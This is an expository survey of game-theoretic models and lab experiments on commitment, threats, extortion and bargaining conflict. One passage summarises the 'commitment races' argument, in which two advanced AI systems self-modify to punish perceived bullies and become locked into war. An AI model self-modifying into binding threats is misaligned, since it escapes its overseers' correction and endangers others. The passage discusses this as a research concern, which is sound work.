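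Leskelä defines commitment ability as an agent's ability to make others' model of its future behaviour match its own model. Under this definition, greater ability could make a bluffer less credible. If shopkeepers believed a threatener's commitments held 30% of the time and then learned the true figure was 10%, he would stop threatening them. Tools that let people check commitments would expose weak ones as well as confirm strong ones, so they could reduce threats where bluffing is common.

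Others might not believe that a threatener is committed, even when it is and tries hard to communicate this. In Li's *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (2026), the party making an offer knows how tempting it will be to go back on its word, but the other party does not. In one of Li's examples, a borrower offers an investor a rate of interest. After the investor lends the money, the borrower can either repay it or default, in which case a court gives the investor whatever assets the borrower has. A borrower with few assets loses little by defaulting, so investors will not believe a promise to pay much interest.

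Under Li's formulas, a borrower known to have assets worth 0.24 can credibly offer at most 20% interest. The investor lends him 0.2, and he gains 0.16. A borrower known to have assets worth at least 0.75 offers 50%, borrows 0.5 and gains 0.25. But if the investor can't tell which borrower he is dealing with, both offer 20% and gain 0.16, so the stronger borrower gets no benefit from being more trustworthy.

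The weaker borrower would otherwise copy the stronger one's offer, collect the larger loan and default. An arrangement in which both offer the same high rate and only the stronger one repays is also unstable, because the stronger borrower could offer slightly less interest. Only a borrower who meant to repay would want to do this, since one who planned to default would save nothing by lowering the rate and would receive a smaller loan. Li assumes that investors would conclude from such an offer that the borrower intends to repay, an assumption game theorists call the Intuitive Criterion.

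If the same held for threats, shopkeepers would treat every threatener as though he had the weakest commitment of any threatener. Suppose some threateners have a binding probability of 0.1 and others 0.5, and shopkeepers assume 0.1 for all. Only 10% would concede, and a threatener at 0.5 would lose about 1.6 on average by making a threat. So he wouldn't make one, and his stronger commitment would do no harm. The example therefore applies only to gains in commitment that targets can observe, or at least to cases where the weakest commitments improve too.

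The parallel is imperfect, however, because Li's model is about promises, which burden their maker when the other party does as asked, whereas threats burden their maker when the other party refuses. A committed threatener and a bluffer gain equally from a concession, but the committed one is worse off after a refusal. He might therefore signal his commitment by demanding less, just as the stronger borrower offers less interest, but Li does not analyse this case. The result gives a reason to doubt that hidden commitment would encourage threats, but does not prove that it wouldn't.

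### Threats that need no commitment

In the example, the threatener burns no shops when *q* is 0, because burning one costs him 4 and nothing makes him do it. Shavell and Spier (2002), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, reach the same conclusion in a model where the threatener can make repeated demands but can carry out the threat only once. If carrying it out would cost him something, he cannot extract any money.

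The situation is different when a blackmailer would benefit from carrying out his threat. Suppose he could sell a compromising letter to a newspaper for 2, and publication would cost the victim 10. They could both gain from a deal in which she pays him between 2 and 10 to destroy the letter. But if he keeps a copy, he can take her money and then sell the copy.

The outcome depends on whether the dealings between blackmailer and victim have a known end. The University of Helsinki's *Schelling on bargaining* (2005), a set of lecture slides, works through a version with a known last day. On that day the blackmailer will sell the letter whether or not the victim has paid, so she pays nothing. On the day before, he knows that waiting will bring him nothing more, so he would sell then, and she again has no reason to pay. The same reasoning applies to every earlier day, so he sells the letter on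 the first day. Shavell and Spier find this outcome in any game with a finite number of periods.

If there is no known last day, the victim can keep the blackmailer quiet with regular payments, because he would lose the later ones if he sold the letter. Suppose both value money received next month at 90% of its value today. Monthly payments from about 0.2 to 1 could then sustain the arrangement. A payment of 0.2 a month forever is worth 2 today, the same as the newspaper's offer, and 1 a month is worth 10, the same as the victim's loss from publication. But there is also an equilibrium in which she pays nothing and he sells the letter immediately.

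Payments can fail to keep the peace if they make the threatener stronger. In *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, Schwarz and Sonin (2004) consider a state that pays a stronger neighbour not to attack. Each payment may improve the neighbour's chances in a later war and so increase the payments needed to prevent one. They show that if both states care only about average gains and losses, some stream of payments still prevents war. If the states are risk-averse, there may be no such stream, because the weaker state may find ever larger payments worse than fighting now.

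For threats like these, low commitment ability doesn't guarantee peace, and some improvements would reduce the danger from the start. Suppose the blackmailer could promise to destroy the letter, and the promise held half the time. It would be worth 5 to the victim and would cost the blackmailer an average of 1 in lost sales, so they could agree on any payment from 1 to 5. The chance of publication would fall from 100% to 50%. If the promise held 80% of the time, the chance would fall to 20%. But more reliable promises would also make compromising letters more valuable to blackmailers, so more people might look for them.

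Schwarz and Sonin also question the claim that costly threats fail without commitment. In their view, the claim depends on the threatener having to choose between doing nothing and carrying out the whole threat. But he may be able to take a visible action that carries only some risk of disaster. Suppose the action has a 10% chance of setting off a disaster that would cost him 4, and that otherwise the victim resumes payments worth 4 to him. On average, he gains 3.2 by taking the action. He needs no commitment to take it, as long as the victim would stop paying for good if the threatener let a missed payment pass.

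Their historical example is the Chevalier d'Eon, an eighteenth-century French diplomat in London whose superiors ordered him home after a feud with his ambassador. He held secret letters about Louis XV's preparations for an invasion of Britain and threatened to reveal them unless the king gave him money and let him stay. Revealing them all could have made him a hated traitor in both countries, so the French court did not take him seriously. He then published a pamphlet of small extracts and hints, which might have led the British to come looking for the rest. The French government let him stay and paid him an allowance.

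In the simplest equilibrium of this kind, the victim always pays and disaster never happens. But Schwarz and Sonin describe another in which the aggressor takes the risk every five years, because the victim would otherwise stop paying. With a 10% chance of war each time, the chance of at least one war within 50 years would be about 65%. So some of these threats may end in disaster even when the aggressor has no binding commitment and carrying out the threat would hurt him. Where threateners can take such risks, the example exaggerates how peaceful the world is before commitment improves.

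### Violence by extortion gangs

*Credible threats in extortion* (Konrad and Skaperdas, 1997) contains the published model closest to the example. A gang decides in advance how much to invest in its ability to punish shops that refuse to pay, and the shops are unsure how much it has invested. With only a few potential victims, the only equilibrium has no extortion. With many, every subgame perfect equilibrium involves extortion and some expected loss from violence.

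The worked example behaves similarly if the threatener must pay a fixed cost, say 16 for enforcers, before he can threaten anyone. With 100 shops, this comes to 0.16 per shop, and threats are worthwhile once *q* exceeds 0.2, as before. With 10 shops, it comes to 1.6 per shop, and *q* has to exceed 0.63. With four or fewer, threats are never worthwhile. More potential victims therefore make it worth having even unreliable commitments, which are the ones that lead to fires.

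Konrad and Skaperdas support two parts of the argument: extortion begins only when it is profitable enough, and once it does, violence can persist even though everyone acts sensibly. But they study a change in the number of victims, so their result doesn't show that better commitment would increase violence. The uncertainty also differs. In the example, shopkeepers know how reliable the threatener is, but he doesn't know what conceding would cost them. In Konrad and Skaperdas's model, the shopkeepers don't know whether the gang has enforcers. This uncertainty may be hard to remove. If the gang could count on every shop to pay, it would have no reason to spend money on enforcers, but if shopkeepers knew it had none, they would have no reason to pay.

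*Extortion* (Konrad and Skaperdas, 1998) also finds that gangs may destroy property in equilibrium, and that they may become more active when the police protect shops better. A policy meant to weaken threats could therefore increase their number. Much of the harm in that paper comes from extortion's long-run effect on what people produce, which the worked example leaves out. Suppose a shopkeeper would earn 4.5 from opening a shop and has to decide before she knows what conceding to a threat would cost her. When *q* is 0.5, she expects to lose 3.75 to extortion, so she opens. Once *q* passes about 0.68, she expects to lose more than 4.5 and never opens, and a count of fires would miss this loss because there is no shop to burn.

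## What happens when both sides can bind themselves?

Unlike the shopkeeper in the worked example, who could only pay or refuse, parties to wage talks, border disputes and lawsuits can often bind themselves. Schelling describes union officials who expect the management to offer $1.60 an hour but stir up their members before the negotiation to insist on $2. The officials would then lose their positions if they settled for less. Suppose the management has also staked its standing with shareholders on paying no more than $1.60. Neither side can now accept the other's terms, so they end up in a strike that neither wanted.

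Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, gave the first formal account of why sensible bargainers might run this risk. In his model, each bargainer announces a demand. If the two demands are incompatible, each then decides whether to stick to its own or back down. A bargainer learns its cost of backing down only after making its demand, and the other side cannot see that cost. When the cost is so high that no deal would be worth it, the commitment binds. According to Dutta's (2011) summary in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, disagreement can occur, and every equilibrium carries some risk of it when very high costs are unlikely.

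A simplified calculation shows why unreliable commitments, rather than reliable ones, rule out a safe agreement. Two people have 100 to share and will split it evenly unless somebody's commitment binds. One has demanded 50, and the other is choosing whether to demand 50 or 60. Demanding 60 gains her 10 if her commitment binds and his does not, but loses her 50 if both bind. If each commitment binds 10% of the time, she gains 10 in 9% of cases and loses 50 in 1%, so she does better on average by demanding 60. If each binds 90% of the time, she still gains 10 in 9% of cases but loses 50 in 81%, so she does better by demanding 50. On this account, more reliable commitment would make it easier to keep the peace.

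### A small cost of committing

Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, reach a much less hopeful conclusion by assuming that trying to commit has a small cost. In their model, each of two bargainers either tries to commit to a share or stays flexible, and an attempt succeeds with probability *q*.

The method is to eliminate dominated strategies, which are those that do worse than some other strategy whatever the rival does. Sensible players never use them, and once both sides have ruled some out, others may become dominated.

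Suppose again, for illustration, that the two sides have 100 to share and that an attempt to bind oneself costs 1. If neither is bound, they get 50 each. If only one is bound, it gets what it demands and the other gets the rest. If both are bound to incompatible demands, they get nothing.

Attempts to claim 50 or less are the first strategies eliminated, because a bargainer who stays flexible gets at least as much against any rival and avoids the cost of the attempt. This removes the safe agreement in which each side commits to 50.

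Every remaining attempt is to commit to a demand for more than 50, so the two sides will clash if both succeed. A demand for 60 leads to a clash with a bound rival just as surely as a demand for 100, but it gains less if the rival turns out not to be bound, so neither side has any reason left to be moderate.

That leaves a choice between claiming everything and staying flexible. Suppose *q* is 0.6 and the rival is attempting to claim everything. A flexible bargainer gets 50 when the rival's attempt fails and nothing when it succeeds, for an average of 20. If she makes the same attempt, she gets 100 in the 24% of cases where only hers succeeds and 50 in the 16% where both fail, for an average of 32, or 31 after the cost. If the rival stays flexible, she gets 79 by making the attempt and 50 by staying flexible. She does better by making the attempt in either case, and so does he.

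Both therefore try to claim everything, and they clash whenever both succeed, which happens with probability *q*².

| Binding probability | Chance of a clash | Each side's average gain | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 44.5 | 11 |
| 0.6 | 36% | 31 | 38 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 8.5 | 83 |

Both bargainers would be better off if neither could commit, but either would lose by holding back alone. In the extortion example, fires started to fall once threats became fairly reliable, because more shopkeepers conceded. Conflict does not start to fall in the same way when both sides can commit, because each tries to bind itself before it learns whether the other is bound. By the time a commitment could persuade the rival, the rival may no longer be free to give way.

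### Why certainty is different

When attempts to commit never fail, a bargainer whose rival is sure to claim everything wins nothing whether she makes the same claim or stays flexible, but staying flexible leaves her better off by 1. Staying flexible is therefore no longer dominated, and three outcomes survive.

In two of them, one side commits and takes everything while the other stays flexible. They don't clash, and the only loss is the cost of one attempt to commit. In the third, each side commits at random, just often enough to make the other indifferent between committing and staying flexible. With these numbers, each commits 98% of the time, they clash 96% of the time, and each gains only 1 on average. In *Disagreement and Authority* (2007), an earlier working paper on irrevocable commitments, Ellingsen and Miettinen conclude that the only workable alternative to costly conflict is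 a very unequal relationship in which one side has authority over the other.

Near-certain commitment differs from certain commitment because there is still a small chance that the rival's commitment has a loophole. Against a rival who attempts to claim everything, a counter-attempt is worth 50*q*(1 − *q*) before its cost, or 12 when *q* is 0.6, 4.5 when it is 0.9 and only 0.5 when it is 0.99. With a cost of 1, counter-attempts stop being worthwhile at a *q* of about 0.98, and the three outcomes appear from there on. If the cost were lower, *q* would have to be even closer to 1 for this to happen.

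An improvement from 0.9 to nearly 1 could thus reduce the chance of a clash from 81% to zero or raise it to 96%. As in the extended crisis game, the peaceful outcomes require both sides to know which of them will commit, and better commitment devices do not give them that knowledge.

### Moderate demands and visible attempts

The figure of 81% also depends on how little a flexible bargainer will accept. In the model she takes any offer, even nothing, whereas responders in the ultimatum game often reject very unequal splits. Suppose instead that neither side would accept less than 20, so neither can usefully claim more than 80. Giving in to a bound rival is now worth 20 instead of nothing. While *q* is below about 0.56, both sides still try to commit every time and clash with probability *q*². Above that, a bargainer who expects the other to try would do better to stay flexible. If both sides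 behave alike, each tries only some of the time, and the chance of a clash levels off at about a third, even at *q* = 1. Better commitment still makes conflict more likely in this version, but most of the increase comes while *q* is below about 0.56.

The order of moves matters even more. Miettinen's survey chapter in *Bargaining* (Karagözoğlu and Hyndman, 2022) describes later papers by Duozhe Li and by Chung and Wood, in which one bargainer sees the other's attempt before deciding whether to make her own. The first mover then asks for less, to leave the second enough that she will not risk a clash. In the example with *q* at 0.6 and no minimum share, he can ask for 69. If she stays flexible, she averages 38.6, slightly more than she would get by trying to claim everything, so she makes no attempt of her own and they never clash. She needs to see exactly how much he has demanded, but not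 whether his attempt succeeded. Miettinen notes that if she sees the demand only through noise that could make any demand look like any other, the inefficient result returns.

Some commitments are so weak that they mainly serve as opening positions. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* gives the example of Alexis Tsipras, the Greek prime minister, who declared in May 2015 that his government could not possibly back down on pensions and labour issues. In July he signed a preliminary agreement that crossed almost all of his "red lines" in return for an €86 billion rescue package.

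In Tatur's model, a slight ability to commit can influence the terms of a deal while causing hardly any conflict. Bargainers see each other's attempts to commit but not whether they have succeeded. If both compromise, they settle between their demands, so demanding more improves a bargainer's settlement. But if the demands are too far apart, a bargainer who is free to compromise will prefer to insist and hope that the other gives way. Suppose the two are sharing 100 and each attempt to commit succeeds 4% of the time. A free bargainer will then compromise only if the demands total no more than 104. Each might therefore ask for 52 and expect to settle for 50. They would fail to agree only if both were bound, about once in 600 negotiations.

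### When everyone knows the cost of backing down

Crawford's bargainers make their demands without knowing the penalty for backing down. In 1996 the economist Abhinay Muthoo studied the case in which both sides know the penalties from the start, and the penalties grow with the size of the concession. He found a single, efficient outcome, in which a bargainer gets a larger share if his penalty would rise more steeply with a slightly larger concession.

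Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, obtains a similar result in a simpler game. Two players demand shares of a sum. If the demands are incompatible, each player chooses once whether to stick to their demand or accept what the other's demand leaves. Suppose the sum is 100 and each player loses 1 for every unit conceded.

A split of 80 to 20 cannot last under these rules. The second player could demand 45 instead of 20, which would make the demands exceed the total by 25. If she then backed down and accepted 20, the penalty of 25 for backing down would leave her at −5, so she would rather have no deal. The first player would still have 30 if he accepted 55 and lost 25 for backing down. He would therefore back down, and she would get her 45. His large demand strengthens her commitment because it leaves her too little to make backing down worthwhile.

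The same argument rules out any split in which either player gets less than a third. Within the remaining range, the players' demands are exactly compatible, so neither has to back down. If the first player's cost of backing down doubles, the range of his possible shares shifts from 33–67 to 50–75. If instead both players' costs rise to 9 per unit, each gets between 47 and 53. In this model, stronger commitment can change the split but never causes a clash.

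Known costs do not guarantee an efficient agreement, however. Miettinen describes a 2005 model by Leventoğlu and Tarar in which the two sides may still make incompatible commitments. They then reach a deal at once, but incur the cost of backing down. In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023), the players make new demands after each failed round. Agreement can then come late, with extreme demands softening over time, but the delay is limited. If the players know each other well enough to drop any plan they could both improve on, they agree immediately.

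Together, these models suggest that the danger comes more from uncertainty, when the sides commit, about which of them will be able to retreat than from the strength of a commitment. A reform that raised the penalty for backing down but also made that penalty public might therefore reduce conflict, while one that strengthened commitments but left their reliability uncertain could increase it.

### Commitments that wear off

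In the 2008 model, a failed negotiation destroys the whole sum because the bargainers cannot try again. Schelling objected to the idea that people can commit never to resume talks. In *Tough negotiations*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014) let the talks continue and the commitments lapse at random. The bargainers still begin with incompatible demands and lose time, but they settle once one side's commitment has lapsed.

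Delays last longer when commitments are more durable. If each side's commitment has a 50% chance of lapsing in any month, at least one lapses in 75% of months and the average wait is about 1.3 months. If the chance is 10%, the average wait is over five months. More durable commitments are therefore worse for the two sides together, although the more firmly committed side gets a larger share. Commitments that lapse quickly also lead to more equal terms.

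Some evidence from strikes is consistent with this account. Miettinen cites a 1988 study by Kiefer, who found that American labour disputes were about as likely to end in any given week however long they had already lasted, as one would expect if commitments lapse at random. Miettinen argues that if strikes happened because each side was gradually finding out what the other would accept, they should become more likely to end as time passed. The evidence from insurance claims is mixed. Kessler found that American car-injury claims did not become more likely to settle with time, while Fenn and Rickman found that British health claims did. Explanations other than lapsing commitments could also produce the pattern in strikes.

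Delay disappears if commitments are very short and both sides know who will make the next offer. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2010) builds on Ariel Rubinstein's model, in which two people take turns making offers and both dislike waiting. In that model, if each values a deal next round at 90% of the same deal today, the person who makes the first offer gets about 53 out of 100. Miettinen and Perea let both sides commit to a minimum share before each round, at a small cost. The commitment expires when the round ends.

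They still agree immediately, but the person who makes the first offer now gets about 47 and the other gets 53. The proposer has no reason to pay for a commitment, since he can offer the other her minimum and keep the rest. Knowing this, she sets her minimum at the most he would give up to avoid another round. Both could commit at the same moment, but they don't clash because only she has a reason to commit.

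### Reputations for stubbornness

A bargainer can also gain from seeming unable to compromise, even if it has made no commitment. In a model published by the economists Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul in 2000, each side has a small chance of being stubborn, meaning it will never accept less than it has demanded. Ordinary bargainers imitate the stubborn ones, hoping the other side will give in first.

Suppose both sides demand 60 out of 100, so that whoever gives in gets 40, and both discount the future at 1% a month. An ordinary bargainer loses about 0.4 by waiting another month and gains 20 if the other side concedes, so she will wait only if the chance of a concession is at least about 2% a month. The longer the standoff lasts, the more convinced each side becomes that the other is stubborn, until every ordinary bargainer has given in. If the two sides are alike, an ordinary bargainer averages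 only 40, the same as if she had given in at the start.

This delay may disappear when stubbornness is extremely rare. In Abreu and Gul's model, if bargainers can imitate stubborn types with a wide range of demands, outcomes typically become efficient as the chance of real stubbornness approaches zero. In Kambe's related 1999 model, each side first chooses a demand and then, with a small probability, becomes stubborn about it. Tatur notes that these bargainers choose compatible demands and settle at once, because anyone who asked for more would set off a standoff.

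### More than two parties

The most direct theoretical evidence that reliable commitments can help comes from models of negotiations among three or more parties. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) models a group that must divide a sum. In each round, members can declare that they will reject any proposal giving them less than some minimum, and each declaration binds with a fixed probability. A randomly chosen member then makes a proposal. If it is rejected, another round begins, and members lose by waiting.

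A declaration may fail to bind because its justification no longer holds. In climate talks, for instance, a country might insist that all countries' obligations be proportional to their emissions per person. If new research then shows that its own emissions per person are much higher than it thought, it has an excuse to reconsider.

When every member must agree, there is always an equilibrium with costly delay. There are also efficient equilibria, but only if declarations bind with a high enough probability and the group is small enough. Suppose the members have declared minimums that the proposer can just afford to meet. A member who asks for more will usually cause the proposal to fail, unless somebody else's declaration doesn't bind and frees up some of the money. If declarations bind 90% of the time and only one other member's declaration matters, the chance that it doesn't bind is 10%.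 With eight others, the chance that at least one doesn't bind is 57%, so asking for more is much more tempting.

More reliable commitments could help keep a small group in an efficient equilibrium if it is already there. But they cannot guarantee that outcome, because the equilibrium with delay still exists. Unlike in the two-person case of 2008, members lose nothing by making declarations, so they can make modest ones.

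Changing the voting rule does more. Miettinen and Vanberg find that if a proposal can pass without every member's consent, every equilibrium is efficient. The others can leave out a member who asks for too much, so members compete to be included in the deal. This remedy is unavailable in a dispute between two parties because any settlement needs the consent of both.

### Commitment races

If committing first is so valuable, both sides have a reason to hurry. The usual illustration is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash. Slantchev's crisis game is a version of Chicken with payoffs of 1 for winning, -1 for yielding and -5 for each side in a clash.

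Suppose the drivers have ten seconds to throw out their steering wheels, and each needs one second to notice that the other has done so. If a driver expects the other to act at a random moment in those ten seconds, she does best to act immediately. She then wins 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time, for an average gain of 0.4. If she plans to wait five seconds, she loses 40% of the time because she sees that the other has already acted, crashes 20% of the time and wins 40% of the time, for an average loss of 1.

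The other driver can make the same calculation. If both act immediately, neither has time to see what the other has done, and they are certain to crash. If they could see each other's actions without delay, one would act first and the other would swerve. They crash because each expects the other not to act immediately. A driver who was sure that the other would do so would be better off swerving, losing 1 instead of 5.

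Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents who choose actions only by their expected consequences could be drawn into races to commit first. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in, and will itself give in to a credible threat. Whoever commits first can therefore greatly influence whoever commits later. An agent counts as first if it chooses without having learned of the other's commitment, even if it chooses later in time, because an agent that has learned of a commitment will adapt to it.

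This gives agents a reason to commit before they have thought carefully. Together they would do better to learn more about the world and each other first, but each gains by committing early. In Kokotajlo's example, two advanced AI systems separately modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. They disagree slightly about what counts as a fair demand, so when they meet years later, each regards the other as a bully and they are locked into war. Kokotajlo is not certain that commitment races are a big problem, but thinks the stakes are high enough to justify much more work on preventing them.

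One reply is that a sound reasoner would not reward others for committing first. Suppose two people have $10 to divide, and one commits to taking $6 or leaving both with nothing. If the other thinks $5 each is fair, she can accept with probability slightly below five-sixths. The first then averages a little under $5, so he would have done better to ask for $5. If he knows in advance that she will respond this way, he gains nothing by committing first.

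This response is much less costly than always refusing, since she still accepts slightly excessive demands most of the time. But it works only if he takes it into account before he commits. If he has already bound himself, perhaps because he expected her to give in, they both end up with nothing about one time in six. They may also disagree about what is fair. If each sincerely believes that $6 is their own fair share, she thinks he is entitled to only $4. By the same rule, she would have to refuse his demand for $6 slightly more than a third of the time to keep him from profiting.

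## What do bargaining experiments find?

The models so far mostly assume that people care only about their own gains and can work out one another's best moves. Laboratory experiments can test these assumptions because researchers set the payoffs, pay people according to their choices and control who can commit. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, compared bargaining without commitment to bargaining in which commitments never failed.

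### Dividing twelve euros

Pairs of students in Jena, Germany, divided 12 euros in whole-euro amounts. One of them, the proposer, suggested a division, and the other, the responder, could accept or refuse it. If they failed to agree, the proposer received 2 euros and the responder nothing, so an agreement was worth 10 euros to the two together. There were three versions:

- **No commitment.** The responder privately chose the smallest amount she would accept, and the proposer made his offer without seeing it. This is the ultimatum game.
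- **Responder only.** The proposer saw the responder's minimum before making his offer, and she could not lower it afterwards.
- **Both.** Each player chose a minimum for themselves at the same time. Both then saw the two minimums, and the proposer made his offer. If the minimums added up to more than 12, no agreement was possible.

If both players care only about money, the proposer should take all 12 euros in the ultimatum game, since the responder gains nothing by refusing. When only the responder can commit, she should demand 10 and leave the proposer the 2 he could get anyway.

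When both can commit, any pair of minimums that adds up to exactly 12 is an equilibrium, as long as the proposer gets at least 2. But, as in the model of Miettinen and Perea, the proposer gains nothing by committing and risks a clash, so the responder should again demand 10. In all three versions, the players should always agree.

The experiment had 288 participants, 96 in each version. They kept the same role for 16 rounds and met a new partner each time.

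In the ultimatum game, about 80% of experienced proposers claimed at least 7 euros for themselves, and responders often refused low offers. Responders who could commit had much the same advantage as these proposers, but about 80% of experienced ones committed to demanding only 5 or 6 euros, and none committed to demanding 10. When both sides could commit, nearly everyone in both roles chose 5 or 6 euros by the end.

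The table shows approximate average earnings in euros, calculated from Chlaß and Miettinen's estimated trends. In the last row, the two players' estimates add up to slightly more than the 12 euros available.

| Who could commit | Proposer, last round | Responder, last round | Both together, first round | Both together, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5.9 | 3.6 | 9.4 | 9.5 |
| Responder only | 5.7 | 5.9 | 9.8 | 11.7 |
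| Both | 6.1 | 6.0 | 8.8 | About 12 |

A pair earned 12 euros if they agreed and 2 if they did not, so pairs' total earnings imply how often they agreed. The agreement rate stayed at about 75% in the ultimatum game. It rose from about 78% to 97% when the responder could commit, and from about 68% to nearly 100% when both players could.

With commitment, responders gained over 2 euros and proposers lost almost nothing, because far fewer negotiations failed. Commitment had been expected to move money from the proposer to the responder without changing how often they agreed. The drop in failed negotiations supports the view that perfect commitment can prevent costly refusals, even when both sides commit at once.

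However, the benefit took time to appear. Chlaß and Miettinen report that commitment made agreement more likely from the start, but the earnings trends suggest that the early differences were small and that pairs in which both could commit may have done slightly worse at first. People in a real dispute may not get 16 attempts, as the participants did.

### Why did people ask for so little?

Chlaß and Miettinen consider four explanations. A dislike of unequal outcomes can explain why responders refuse low offers, but it does not easily explain why responders who could commit asked for so much less than proposers did in the ultimatum game, where the incentives were almost the same.

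Another possible explanation is that people make mistakes, but make costly ones less often. A responder might then avoid demanding 10, because the proposer would lose nothing by refusing and might well refuse. But this doesn't explain why proposers committed to 6 when both could commit. If the responder's choice is at all unpredictable, a proposer earns more on average by waiting to see it.

Chlaß and Miettinen favour the other two explanations, reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity. In their reciprocity model, a player becomes spiteful if the other's move rules out an equal share. The model fits the data well if a spiteful player counts each euro the other receives as a loss of two-thirds of a euro.

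If a responder commits to 7, the proposer could keep 5, but the responder's 7 would feel to him like a loss of 4.67. Accepting would be worth only 0.33 to him and refusing is worth 2, so he refuses. He accepts a commitment to 6 because it still allows an equal split and so causes no spite. In the ultimatum game, however, a responder will accept as little as 4, because if she refuses, she gets nothing and the proposer still gets 2.

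This explanation depends on the players receiving unequal payoffs if they fail to agree. If both received nothing, then by the same calculation a proposer could claim 7 in the ultimatum game, and a responder could commit to 7 when only she could commit, so the two versions would again be symmetric. Repeating the experiment with equal payoffs from failure would therefore help to show whether commitment itself makes people more moderate.

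In the ultimatum game, the proposer can choose among many divisions, while the responder can only accept or refuse. According to the equal-opportunity explanation, a responder who commits makes their positions more equal by removing some of the proposer's options. A questionnaire on moral reasoning provides some support. Responders who relied more on arguments about equal rights held out for more in the ultimatum game, but this link disappeared when they could commit. The evidence is only suggestive, because the corresponding link among proposers changed direction over the 16 rounds in two versions of the game.

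Whichever explanation is right, the two students had done nothing to earn the 12 euros, so an equal split was an obvious point of agreement. Simultaneous bargainers need a shared way to choose compatible commitments, and the equal split provided one. An extortionist and a shopkeeper have no such obvious point of agreement, so they may not match the students' near-perfect efficiency.

### When people can choose how firmly to commit

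In *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility* (Chen, Wang and Zong, 2023), the responder chose a minimum acceptable offer and a penalty she would pay if she accepted less. The proposer saw both before making an offer.

Suppose two people are dividing 100, and one commits to accepting no less than 50, with a penalty of 30 if she backs down. If the other offers 40, she can accept, pay the penalty and keep 10, so her commitment is only partly credible. If the penalty were 50 or more, she could never gain by backing down.

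Proposers conceded more when the penalty was high enough to make the responder's commitment fully credible, but fewer than 40% of responders set it that high. Women and people who disliked inequality were more likely to choose a partly credible commitment. Fear that the proposer was also holding out for a large share probably does not explain why responders left themselves an escape route. Chlaß and Miettinen report that telling responders about the proposer's commitment did not change how they committed.

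If people often leave their commitments weak even when stronger ones are available and profitable, commitment devices could improve a great deal while most actual commitments remained partial.

People can also commit by having a delegate bargain for them. In a 2001 experiment, Fershtman and Gneezy had people play the ultimatum game through delegates whose incentives the other side could see. Chlaß and Miettinen report that delegates benefited whichever side sent them, proposer or responder. But the two sides did not commit simultaneously, so the experiment did not test the risk that their commitments would clash.

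### Threats that nothing enforces

A threat can change behaviour even if nothing binds the person who makes it. *Threats*, a preliminary draft by Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2019), reports an experiment on this with 294 participants, who played 20 rounds each. In a typical round, the first player could share, which gave her $7 and the second player $13, or grab, which gave her $17 and left him $3. If she grabbed, he could accept the $3 or punish her by leaving them both with nothing. In half of the sessions, he could send her a written message before her final decision.

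The first player shared in 58% of rounds when messages were allowed and 41% when they were not. If second players were purely self-interested, they would never punish, so messages should make no difference. Just over half of the messages contained a threat. In the simpler of the two games, second players punished 43% of grabs after sending a threat and 18% after sending some other message.

Overall, second players punished about 30% of grabs whether or not messages were allowed. But grabs were less common with messages, so the share of all rounds ending in punishment fell from about 18% to 13%. This drop accounts for the average gain of $1.05 per pair that Dufwenberg and colleagues report.

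The players' stated expectations help to explain the result. In the simpler game, first players thought on average that a grab would be punished 41% of the time without messages and 60% with them. Second players' stated chance of punishing rose only from 38% to 45%, so belief in the threats rose more than willingness to carry them out. In the shopkeeper example, a change like this means that threats people would have made anyway lead to fewer fires.

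Dufwenberg and colleagues attribute the extra willingness to punish to anger. Someone who has made a threat expects it to work, so defiance is more frustrating. The difference also appears when they compare the same player across rounds, so it doesn't arise just because people who are more inclined to punish send more threats. But a player may choose to threaten in the rounds when he already means to punish.

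Earlier experiments give mixed results on whether people carry out their threats. Dufwenberg and colleagues cite a 2004 experiment by Ellingsen and Johannesson in which participants made nine threats. Five were tested, and participants carried out only one. But in a 2003 ultimatum experiment by Croson and colleagues, responders who threatened to reject low offers received better offers and were more likely to reject low ones.

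People also seem to learn when threats work. In 2015, García and colleagues studied a sequential hawk-dove game, which is related to Chicken but has one player move after the other. With repetition, players learned that threats could work in their favour, and deterrence depended on how credible the threat was. Dufwenberg and colleagues also found that the use of threats rose over roughly the first half of their sessions. Both findings are consistent with people making more threats when threats work, but neither experiment tested what happens when a binding device becomes more reliable.

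A reputation for stubbornness can take the place of a binding device. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) tested Abreu and Gul's model, in which ordinary bargainers imitate stubborn ones. Their participants imitated the stubborn types, but they made aggressive demands more often and took longer to agree than the model predicts. In theory, an outside option, such as another buyer, can remove the advantage of seeming stubborn. Heggedal and colleagues studied the role of outside options in a 2022 experiment.

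### When one side knows more

In the experiment with 12 euros, both players knew what each would lose if they failed to agree. Hoffmann, Mihm and Weimann (2014), in *To Commit or not to Commit?*, studied a case in which players lacked this information and found that commitment could make agreement less likely.

Each of two players could make a contribution worth 10 to the other. Contributing had a net cost of between 1 and 9, which only the contributor knew. The first player could ask for or offer a payment in return for both contributing. In half of the sessions, the rules required the first player to contribute whatever happened.

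Suppose contributing costs the first player 4. If he is not bound, his best move is to ask for a payment of 2, which the second player will accept if her cost is below 8. If he is bound, she will receive his contribution anyway, so he has to pay her to contribute. His best offer is 5, which she will accept only if her cost is no more than 5.

In the version closest to this theory, players reached agreement 72% of the time without the commitment and 36% with it. The gap narrowed and was no longer statistically significant when players could choose whether to contribute after an offer failed. When they could also chat beforehand, agreement became more common both with and without the commitment, but the gap was significant again.

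This commitment was an unconditional promise, so the result is weak evidence about threats. But it shows that a perfectly reliable commitment can reduce agreement if it gives away something the player could have bargained with.

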